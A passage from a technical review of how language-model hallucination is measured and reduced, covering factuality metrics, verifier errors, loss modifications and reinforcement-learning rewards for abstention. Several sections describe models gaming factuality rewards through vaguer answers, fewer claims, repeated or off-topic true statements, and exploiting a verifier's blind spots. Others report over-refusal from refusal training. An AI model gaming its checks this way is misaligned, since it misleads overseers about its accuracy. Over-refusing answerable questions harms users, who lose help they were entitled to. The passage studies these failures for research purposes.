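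The table shows each metric's agreement with the labels as a weighted F1 score, which penalizes both missed hallucinations and false alarms. A perfect metric scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

| Answers | Critic | GPT judge | UniEval consistency | K-BERTScore | Q² | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Begin, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
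| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The judge had the best average, but it came first on only two of the five sets. Critic did well on Begin but no better than guessing on HaluEval, while Q² did well on HaluEval's questions. A metric that works on one kind of text may therefore fail on another, which is a problem for developers who train on many kinds of prompt.

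UniEval's 0.75 on the first set is misleading. At the cut-off that gave its best score, it labelled 2,949 of 2,950 answers as hallucinated, and people had also labelled most of them as hallucinated. Those labels would be useless as a reward, because almost no change to an answer would change its label. Kulkarni and colleagues also found mostly weak correlations between metrics, and on Begin, UniEval's consistency score tended to fall as the judge's score rose.

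The team then scored answers by 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and the dialogue set FaithDial. The judge's scores improved with model size on both. Size had no significant effect on Critic scores for FaithDial or on K-BERTScore for TruthfulQA, and scores on some metrics got worse as models grew. Whether scale appears to reduce hallucination can depend on the metric. Some of the conflict arose because Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their K-BERTScore but raised their scores from Critic and the judge.

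Most metrics also showed that instruction tuning, a form of post-training on examples of requests and good replies, reduced hallucination. They showed the same for decoding methods that favour the most probable text instead of sampling at random, as in the knowledge-graph experiment.

### Errors by experts and by automatic checkers

Human labels are the usual standard for judging a checker, but people disagree about what is true. *NewsBench* (2026) asked experts to verify claims in AI-written news reports. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disputes were about how strictly to read a claim, such as how many countries justify the phrase "most states". Reviewers also rechecked more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous.

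*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured expert error directly. Specialists with PhD-level knowledge checked reports that AI search agents had written on their own subjects, without being told which claims were already known to be true or false. They labelled only 60.8% of these known claims correctly. Four in five of the known claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have mislabelled at least 24% of the false ones, even if they also mislabelled every true one.

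Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which the experts reviewed evidence from AI checkers whose verdicts differed from the existing labels. Experts therefore seem better at judging a disagreement when given evidence than at finding errors unaided. The team's own checker, which processes whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them, was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on the resulting benchmark. SAFE's designers built it for simpler facts, such as those in biographies, so the gap shows only that it transfers poorly to research reports.

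Splitting claims into smaller ones can help automatic checkers, but the gain depends on how complex the claims are. In *CREDENCE*, splitting raised accuracy by 25.8 points on complex scientific claims and by 0.2 points on claims that were already simple. All six language models that Niwa and colleagues tested as checkers were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Average accuracy over all claims therefore overstates a checker's accuracy on the claims that directly answer the question, where some of its most consequential mistakes occur.

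### Detection from true examples alone

Developers have far more true text than labelled errors, so a detector that could learn from true text alone would be valuable. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* studies this with a list of possible worlds, each defined by its true statements. The detector receives the true statements of the actual world one at a time and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After each true statement, it outputs a guess about whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is right.

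The paper proves that a detector can succeed in every such case only if it could also identify its world from the true statements. Gold and Angluin had already shown that this kind of identification is impossible for many collections of worlds.

For example, number the possible statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one world, all of them are true. In each of the others, only those up to some number are true. Suppose the model produces every statement. After the detector has seen statements 1 to 1,000, it cannot tell whether statement 1,001 is false or has not arrived yet. Whatever it guesses, the next statements can prove it wrong, and this can go on forever. Labeling one false statement ends the guessing, because the detector then knows that the model produces a falsehood.

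(The paper's own illustration, in which each world consists of the multiples of one number, is in fact a solvable case. The smallest multiple eventually arrives and identifies the world. The theorem does not depend on this example.)

The theorem assumes a detector with unlimited time and computing power, true examples without errors, and statements that are all clearly true or false. Real detectors have none of these advantages, which strengthens the negative result. But the result applies to detectors that judge the whole model rather than a single answer, and whose only evidence about the world is a list of true statements. A search-based checker may also know that each person has only one birthday, so it can use a page that gives the right date to rule out the other 364.

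The paper also proves that labelled falsehoods make detection possible, but the proof assumes that the detector eventually gets a correct label for every possible statement, which no developer can provide.

### When the score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model samples during training, which can require many more checks than a one-time evaluation. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 4,000 prompts with four answers to each, so even this small run needed around 16,000 checks. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer, so checking them one after another would have taken about 22 days. Running steps in parallel cut the time to less than five seconds per answer, but the checker then occupied 32 high-end processors, as many as the training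 itself.

Human labels would cost much more. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of $4 per answer, or $64,000 for the run's 16,000 answers. In the Japanese study, three professional annotators judged each claim from scratch, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim, or $84 per answer. At that price, labeling the run would cost about $1.35 million.

A checker's errors are a problem, as well as its cost. If it wrongly accepts one rare kind of answer, the mistake hardly affects a benchmark score. But in training, that kind of answer earns a high reward, so the model learns to give it more often.

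A model can raise a score based on the share of supported claims by writing less. An answer with one correct fact scores 100%, the same as an answer with 50 correct facts, which is much harder to write. Some versions of FActScore therefore penalise answers with fewer than ten claims. A model can also raise its score by making vague claims. In the medical study, the library check wrongly accepted claims so general that many documents seemed to support them. Similarly, a model that does not know a person's birthday could write that the person was born in the twentieth century.

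Rewarding the number of supported claims as well can make answers less relevant. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the supported share, it rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. When they added a reward for detail, the supported share rose to 74.5%, but the judge preferred the trained model's answers only 36.9% of the time. The model had added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked to identify Leon Wildes called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

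Counting repeated claims can do little harm in evaluation but become a serious problem in training. Wanner and colleagues filtered repeated and uninformative claims out of model-written biographies, which cut the average number of claims from 43 to 24 but lowered the score only from 33.0% to 32.3%. A model trained to raise this score would have an incentive to repeat true claims, which the models that wrote the biographies did not have.

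Human graders do not solve this problem. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites evidence that training on human preferences can make a model more persuasive, so people accept its wrong answers more often.

Labels can also go out of date. Niwa and colleagues judged that 46% of their questions, such as whether a headset has a particular app, had answers that could change. Scoring against a stored answer may therefore penalise a model for being right. Checking against a live search avoids this, but the same answer may then receive different scores at different points in training.

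Other claims have no settled label. Annotators could not decide on a label for 29% of the Japanese claims, although they had candidate sources for almost all of them. If such claims score the same as an abstention, inventing details that no source covers carries no risk for the model. If they count as false, the model learns to leave out poorly documented facts.

### A verifier that passes one false answer in ten

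With an error penalty of L = 3, answering pays only above 75% confidence. Now suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also passes 10% of wrong ones at random. A wrong answer then earns 1 a tenth of the time and −3 otherwise:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.6

The effective penalty is 2.6, so answering has a positive expected reward when the probability of being correct is above 2.6/3.6, or 72%. In general, if the threshold with a perfect verifier is *t* and the verifier accepts a fraction *a* of false answers, the new threshold is (*t* − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

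| Wrong answers passed | Average score of a wrong answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3 | 75% |
| 10% | −2.6 | 72% |
| 50% | −1 | 50% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% |

Random errors at a rate of 10% therefore do little harm, and a developer who knew the rate could restore the original threshold by raising L to about 3.4. Rejecting right answers matters more here. If the verifier also rejects 10% of them, a right answer scores only 0.6 on average and the threshold rises to 81%, so the model would abstain more often than the developer intended.

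But a verifier's errors are seldom random. It might catch nine kinds of falsehood every time and always miss a tenth kind, such as invented details in an obscure field. If all ten kinds are equally common at first, the verifier passes 10% of false answers. Every falsehood of the tenth kind earns a reward of 1, however unsure the model is, so training makes that kind more common. The share of false answers that pass can then rise far above 10%, and the measured hallucination rate can fall while the true rate rises. To detect this, the developer has to check new answers with a different verifier during training, because an error rate measured beforehand applies only to the old mix of answers.

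### Exact checks and agreement between answers

Hallucination is much easier to measure when a program can compare an answer with a known result. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. The models had to choose between the two names, so the researchers could count errors exactly, without claim splitting or search. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the error rate on 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The study defines hallucination as an answer that conflicts with the conditions in the prompt, and it did not let models abstain.

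Package registries, compilers and arithmetic also allow exact checks, using almost no compute per answer. Such checks can still reward guessing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that a check on the final answer alone cannot distinguish a derivation from a guess that the model then tested. It suggests that training on such rewards may teach models to search for an answer that fits instead of giving up, but does not test this. Penalizing errors would discourage blind guesses, but not a search that reliably finds the right answer.

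For questions without a reference answer, agreement between repeated answers gives a signal that needs no labels, as in the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a similar method, SelfCheckGPT, which uses contradictions between sampled answers as a sign of hallucination. The method is compatible with the impossibility theorem because it adds the assumption that a model's true statements are more stable than its false ones.

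Treating agreement between a model's answers as a sign of truth is reasonable when the model's uncertainty shows in those answers. If it spreads its guesses evenly over 365 birthdays, two answers agree only once in 365 tries on average. If it puts 90% of its probability on one wrong date, they agree about 81% of the time, and the check usually passes the false answer. Rewarding agreement alone would encourage this kind of repeated error, because a model can earn the reward by giving the same date every time. Agreement is therefore safer as a check on a model that has not been trained on it, or alongside labelled answers that would expose a repeated mistake.

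## Changing the loss on training text

Sampling answers and checking each one takes a lot of work, so many researchers have tried to reduce hallucination while still training on a fixed body of text. They penalise unwanted tokens, change how much each example counts, or edit the text to include admissions of ignorance. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, surveyed many kinds of remedies, including changed training objectives, and concluded that no single approach eliminates hallucination.

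### Lowering the probability of listed tokens

Unlikelihood training makes the loss depend on how a model divides the probability left over from the token that actually occurs. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, add a term for every token c on a list of unwanted ones:

loss = −log q(correct token) − α × (sum of log(1 − q(c)) over the list)

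The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. In the sentence "Paris is in France", the model gave "France" a probability of 0.8. If "Spain" is on the list and α is 1, the penalty adds 0.16 nats to the loss when the model gives "Spain" a probability of 0.15, but only 0.01 nats when that probability is 0.01. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.22 nats in both cases.

Someone has to supply the list of words that the loss penalizes. Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models repeating themselves, so they listed the words that had already occurred in the passage, which a program can find without information about what is true. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most probable word. With ordinary training, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The new loss reduced the model's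 rate to 28.3%.

In a second version, the model continues a passage and the loss penalises repeated sequences in that continuation. After 1,500 such updates, the ordinary model's repeats fell from 44.2% to 13.7%, while its perplexity went from 25.64 to 25.42. Cross-entropy therefore barely changed, by less than 0.01 nats, despite a large change in what the model wrote.

This second version does train on the model's own output, but its labels mark repetition, not falsehood. In one published continuation, a basketball player joins the All-NBA First Team, a professional honour, and becomes a finalist for the Naismith Award, a college prize, within five weeks. The passage contains little repetition but is hardly credible. A developer could replace the repetition detector with a fact-checker, but that would bring back the checker's costs and errors. Penalising one wrong birthday would also leave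 the other 363 wrong dates unpenalised.

### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

Some training text teaches models to add unsupported details. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) give the example of a headline about a new Microsoft operating system that includes the word "Thursday", although the passage the model has to summarise mentions no day. They read 300 headlines from a widely used dataset and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest.

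Loss truncation uses this difference to discard suspect examples without labels:

1. Train on everything with ordinary cross-entropy for a while, because losses at the start of training carry little information.
2. Keep a running record of recent losses and find the cut-off above which a chosen share of examples falls.
3. Set the loss of every example above the cut-off to zero, so that the model learns nothing from it.

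In their main experiment, Kang and Hashimoto discarded 60% of the examples. Crowd workers rated how well the source supported each headline. The average rating was 3.79 for the new method, 3.51 for an ordinary model using the best standard way of choosing words, and 3.63 for headlines written by people. But the new method also included a selection step, which generated many headlines and kept one from the 10% with the lowest loss. The ordinary model had no such step, so the ratings do not show how much of the gain came from the changed loss.

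High loss shows that a model finds a text hard to predict, not that the text is false. In the birthday example, a model that has not learned the date has a far higher loss on replies that give the correct date than on "I don't know". If training drops the half of the replies with the highest loss, it drops every reply with the correct date, so the model learns to say "I don't know" and never learns the birthday. But a popular myth has a low loss, so it stays in the training data.

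Flores and Cohan (2024) tested the assumption that training examples with unsupported details have a higher loss than others. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* reports their results on five datasets for summarising or simplifying text. Before fine-tuning, these examples did not have a higher loss. After one pass through the data they did, but the losses of the two groups still overlapped heavily. Ordinary words made up most of each example and obscured the difference in loss on names, dates and numbers. Flores and Cohan therefore tried a cut-off based only on the loss of those details, and also tried deleting the unsupported sentences from the training data.

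The table gives the share of outputs with at least one name, date, number or similar detail that the source does not contain.

| Dataset | Ordinary loss | Truncation by whole example | Truncation by names, dates and numbers | Unsupported sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
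| ASSET (general sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| XSum (news) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% |

Whole-example truncation helped on all five datasets, but only a little on three of them. The finer version was better on two and worse on three. On XSum, supported names and numbers had a higher average loss after training than unsupported ones (1.35 against 0.95), so a filter based on loss would tend to remove the wrong examples. On Cochrane, where the improvement was large, a standard measure of overlap with the reference summaries fell from 44.7 to 21.8.

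Deleting unsupported sentences worked far better than truncation on CNN/DailyMail. Those sentences can be found by comparing each summary with its source article, but a base model's training text has no such source.

Truncation multiplies the loss on each example by 0 or 1. Weighted cross-entropy allows any multiplier, so a developer could give more weight to reliable text or to a language with few documents. The weights change the distribution the model learns. For a given prompt, the loss is lowest when the model's probability for each reply is proportional to the reply's weight times its frequency in the text.

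Suppose a developer gives "I don't know" a weight of 9 in the birthday example and leaves the dates at 1. A model now does best by abstaining 90% of the time instead of 50%, whether or not it has learned the date, because the weight is the same in both cases. This cuts false replies from 50% to 10% for a model that has not learned the date, but it cuts right answers by the same amount for a model that has. To avoid the drop in right answers, the developer has to make the target depend on what the model has learned.

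### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, make the target depend on the model's prediction. They add a new token, IDK, to the vocabulary. When the model's most probable token is not the one in the text, part of the target moves from the correct token to IDK. The share that moves is

λ = ½ × (1 − q(correct token) / q(most probable token))

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of France", and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5, "France" 0.2 and IDK 0.01. Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. The loss is 0.7 × −log 0.2 plus 0.3 × −log 0.01, or 2.51 nats. If the model moves 0.2 of probability from "Germany" to IDK, λ falls to 0.17 and the loss falls to 1.60. Ordinary cross-entropy would be 1.61 in both cases.

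The factor of ½ means that the target never gives IDK more weight than the correct token in any one sentence. The model can still learn to give IDK the most probability over many sentences. For a thousand people whose birthdays the model has not learned, the correct date varies from person to person, while IDK is part of the target each time. When the model's top choice is correct, λ is 0 and an extra term, −log(1 − q(IDK)), penalises probability placed on IDK. Without these safeguards, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on IDK everywhere.

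λ responds mainly to confident mistakes, although Cohen and colleagues describe it as a measure of uncertainty. If a model puts 90% on a wrong birthday, λ is almost 0.5. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the correct date is as probable as any other, so λ is 0 even though the model has no information about the birthday. Real predictions are rarely that even. When the most probable date is twice as probable as the correct one, λ is 0.25.

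The method needs no labels or questions. The team continued the pretraining of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a billion tokens of general text, and then had it complete factual sentences. Control training on the same text with the ordinary loss made little difference. The table gives right and wrong answers per 100 questions, calculated from the published precision and recall. The last two columns are for semantic entropy, a check that needs no extra training. It samples several answers and abstains unless most agree in meaning.

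| Test | Original: right | Original: wrong | IDK: right | IDK: wrong | Sampling check: right | Sampling check: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 | 51.9 | 40.6 | 16.5 | 38.9 | 16.6 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 | 28.8 | 65.5 | 8.5 | 65.4 | 8.9 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 | 54.2 | 44.3 | 17.2 | 44.5 | 18.9 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 19.7 | 52.5 | 24.1 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 64.5 | 20.5 | 5.7 | 20.4 | 9.3 |

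On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the IDK model gave fewer than half as many wrong answers and lost no accuracy. On PopQA, it gave 15 fewer right answers and almost 59 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which raised its score at an error penalty of L = 1 from −29 to about 15. The sampling check achieved most of these reductions in wrong answers too, so much of the practical benefit of the new loss is that the model needs to answer each question only once.

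The results for long text are weaker. Most tokens in an essay state no fact, and many have several good alternatives. If the text has "great" and the model preferred "good", the loss counts this as an error and moves part of the target to IDK. When Cohen and colleagues tested summarisation, they had to ignore the IDK token because the model was likely to produce it so often. They suggest applying the loss only to tokens such as names. The method also failed on very small models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, because the starting probability of IDK rounded to zero. This made the loss enormous, and the models' recall collapsed.

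If a document repeats a myth and the model predicts the truth, the loss pushes the model towards the myth and towards IDK.

### Refusals built from the model's own mistakes

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ask the model each training question once and compare its answer with a reference. They then add "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model was right, and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The model trains on this edited text with ordinary cross-entropy. In a variant, an admission of ignorance replaces the answer.

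The main measure in the R-Tuning paper is average precision, which reaches 100% if the model is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. It raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's score on familiar MMLU subjects from 51.9% to 68.9%. Some other gains were under half a point, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's score on unfamiliar topics from another test fell from 78.1% to 74.6%. Like other confidence scores, average precision does not count false statements, and a wrong date is still false if the model adds "I am unsure".

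The method remains common. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the version that replaces answers with refusals, citing its wide adoption.

The best-known side effect of refusal training is over-refusal, where the model declines questions it could have answered correctly. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report that refusal training cut accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA, and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. At L = 1, losing 16.5 right answers per 100, as on TriviaQA, still raises the score if the training also removes more than 16.5 wrong answers. At a lower penalty, it would have to remove more.

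Zhu and colleagues identify two causes. First, the model's internal representations of two questions can be almost identical even though the training target is an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other. Second, fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer, while the labels stay the same. When the team briefly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on questions it already answered well, its chance of being right improved on 69% of the questions where that chance had been below one half. With labels collected beforehand, the model would still be trained to refuse many of these. The team therefore drops questions on which the model improves during such a trial run and favors examples where the model's confidence matches its correctness.

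Other post-training can also make the problem worse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that teaching models to refuse unsafe requests before teaching them to refuse questions beyond their knowledge substantially reduced general ability and factual correctness, while the reverse order preserved both.

### Learning to check an answer without learning the mistake

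A model can also learn to test its own answer before deciding whether to abstain. The difficulty is that examples of catching a mistake must contain one, and ordinary cross-entropy would train the model to write it. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, address this by leaving false passages out of the loss. Their method, VeriFY, builds a written check for each training question:

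1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model writes a related question that probes the answer, for example by rephrasing the original.
3. The first model answers the related question separately.
4. It answers the original question again, with the related question and answer in view.
5. A judge model decides whether the first and second answers to the original question agree. If they do, the text ends with an answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

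Reference answers show which answers to the original question are false, and two judge models label the answers to the related one. The researchers keep only examples in which a right first answer passed the check or a wrong one failed it. They then compare three rules for the loss:

- No masking trains on every step.
- Minimal masking skips only the false answers.
- Span masking skips everything up to and including the last false answer.

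If the first and second answers to the original question are false and the answer to the related question is true, minimal masking leaves steps 1 and 4 out of the loss. Span masking leaves out steps 1 to 4 and trains only on the verdict and the abstention. Both methods keep the skipped text in the model's context, so the model can learn to react to a mistake without learning to make it.

The team tested eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on TriviaQA. The table shows the models' average results per 100 questions, along with scores under two error penalties. "Refusal training" teaches a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong.

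| Training | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 66.9 | 29.7 | 37 | −22 |
| Refusal training | 53.2 | 8.6 | 45 | 27 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 59.4 | 10.2 | 49 | 29 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 62.7 | 12.0 | 51 | 27 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 63.0 | 12.4 | 51 | 26 |

All four methods removed more than half of the wrong answers, and VeriFY kept more right answers than refusal training did. The case for masking is less clear, because in five of the eight models both kinds of masking left more wrong answers than no masking. This conflicts with Altinisik and colleagues' argument that training without masking reinforces falsehoods. Masking did preserve right answers in all eight models, so it has a small advantage at L = 1 and none at L = 3.

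The ability carried over to other questions to some extent. After training on TriviaQA with minimal masking, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model got 42% of its attempted answers wrong on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, down from 50%.

### Labels from an earlier or different model

These methods add information about errors to the training text, but most still compute the loss only after passages that somebody prepared in advance. A falsehood affects such a loss only if it is already in the data or on a list, however the developer weights or masks the loss. The loss does not depend on what the model would write when continuing its own text.

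R-Tuning and VeriFY narrow this gap by collecting the model's answers first. But those answers describe the model only at the time of collection, and they fit other models poorly. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on checks written by Gemma-2-9B, it abstained on only 0.3% of questions, compared with about 30% after training on its own checks. VeriFY also leaves false answers out instead of penalizing them, so if the trained model starts to make a new kind of mistake, the loss does not reflect it.

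Another open question is how these methods work at larger scale. The largest model in the R-Tuning, IDK and VeriFY experiments had 13 billion parameters, and only the IDK experiments changed the loss on general pretraining text. Cohen and colleagues started those from finished base models because training competitive ones from scratch would have cost too much, and because their loss relies on a model that already predicts text well. They trained on a billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Chinchilla was trained on. Their work shows that a short period of training with a different loss can teach a base model to abstain, but it doesn't show how that loss would affect what a model learns over a full pretraining run.

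## Rewarding truthful answers with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a verifier scores the model's latest answers throughout training, so training can respond to new kinds of mistake, which a loss on fixed text cannot do. This scoring is the closest thing in use to a loss that counts hallucinations. Several methods published since 2025 have more than halved the wrong answers of small models, mostly by teaching them when to abstain.

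### Ranked pairs of answers

Earlier work ranked a model's answers instead of scoring them during training. Tian and colleagues (2023) and FLAME, by Lin and colleagues (2024), used automatic checkers such as FActScore to decide which of two answers was more factual. They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(q(better)/q₀(better)) − log(q(worse)/q₀(worse))])

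Here q is the current model, q₀ is the original one, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63.

The pairs come from answers collected before training, so they go out of date as the model changes. Three teams have compared DPO with reinforcement learning on fresh answers, and the gap varies a great deal:

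- Xilun Chen and colleagues, who built the fast version of VeriScore, raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 67.8% with DPO and to 68.1% with reinforcement learning. But a judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, against 54.4% for the other model.
- Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, cut the share of unsupported claims from 61.9% to 53.4% with DPO and to 37.5% with reinforcement learning.
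- Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, found that DPO left wrong answers to one set of questions at about 44%, while reinforcement learning cut them to 19%. Collecting new pairs after each round brought the DPO figure down to 29.5% by the third round, but it rose to 33.9% in the fourth.

### One step of online training

All the main methods below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of the policy gradient described earlier. In each step, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a verifier's labels determine their rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines whether training makes that answer more or less probable. GRPO limits the size of each change, and most versions also subtract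 a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, to keep the model close to the original.

Suppose a model gives eight replies to a question about a birthday, of which one is right, three are abstentions and four are wrong. The table shows each reply's advantage under two rewards, before any division.

| Reward | Right | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
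| 1 if right, otherwise −1 | 1.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 1.375 | 0.375 | −0.625 |

The first reward makes abstentions rarer, and the second makes them more common. Training with the first reward can discourage an abstention when another reply in the group is right, but it never encourages one. If none of the replies is right, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group.

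The second reward reinforces an abstention whenever wrong replies outnumber right ones, which is the 50% threshold for an error penalty of L = 1. The example shows that Wei and colleagues overgeneralise when they describe abstention as penalised in any group that also contains a right answer.

### A reward for correctness alone

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning has rewarded only correct answers. The clearest evidence that this encourages guessing comes from Wei and colleagues, who trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on such a reward. When the model had no documents to consult, its right answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7% on average across four question sets. Its wrong answers rose more than twice as much, from 53.1% to 63.3%, and it stopped abstaining.

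When the questions came with documents, however, the same reward raised the share of right answers from 37.7% to 52.2% and lowered the share of wrong ones from 54.1% to 47.7%. A reward for correctness can therefore reduce hallucination if training makes the model better at finding the answer.

Damani and colleagues measured the effect on calibration by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They asked it to state its confidence in each answer, sorted the answers into ten bins by stated confidence, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. This calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six datasets not used in training.

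Those two final figures equal the trained model's error rates, 37% and 46%. The model would get the same figures by stating 100% confidence in every answer, and on HotpotQA almost all of its stated confidences were above 90%. The HotpotQA figure therefore fell because the model gave more right answers, not because its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

The same training barely worsened the calibration of two other models. On the unfamiliar datasets, calibration error stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2 and rose from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. These experiments are stronger evidence that correctness rewards fail to correct overconfidence than that they cause it.

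GPT-4 is the best-known case of calibration getting worse. The OpenAI charts mentioned earlier show it was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than after pretraining alone. But GPT-4's training drew on human preferences, so the charts do not isolate the effect of rewarding correctness. They also show the probabilities given to multiple-choice options, which can differ from a confidence stated in words. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that models trained on human preferences were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their underlying probabilities.

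Released reasoning models also make more unsupported statements than related models without long reasoning. Xilun Chen and colleagues found that 55.3% of the claims in DeepSeek-R1's long answers lacked support, compared with 45.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The figures were 61.7% for QwQ-32B and 48.6% for Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers suspect the cause is training on mathematics and code that did not address factuality, but the models in each pair also differ in other ways.

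### Separate values for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers

The main reward in *TruthRL* is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the case L = 1. A judge model compares each answer with a reference. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without web pages to consult.

Without documents, Llama's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%. With documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. On the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the trained model abstained 84.5% of the time.

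The gain carried over to three question sets the model had not trained on. Without documents, Llama's average rate of wrong answers fell from 56% to 22%, while right answers fell from 29% to 28%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and accuracy rose slightly. By contrast, the team's version of R-Tuning abstained on 91.3% of the math problems.

Qwen lost more accuracy as it became more cautious. Without documents, its wrong answers across the four question sets fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers also fell by almost a fifth, from 22.7% to 18.6%. *KARL* (2026) describes over-refusal and lost accuracy as a continuing problem for methods that explicitly reward abstention.

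The team also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for an abstention and concluded that 0 was best. But it compared the three models by right answers minus wrong answers, the same rule used to train the model with a reward of 0. A reward of 0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of L = 3, so that model should also be tested at L = 3.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
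|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 31 | −23 |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 35 | 3 |

At L = 3, the reward of 0.5 gives the best result, and the default model does slightly worse than one that never answers. The best reward therefore depends on how heavily an error counts, as the theory predicts.

The choice of verifier had an even larger effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple rule-based check, the trained model answered 3.6% of the questions incorrectly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest. This was probably because the rule rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so the model was seldom rewarded for answering.

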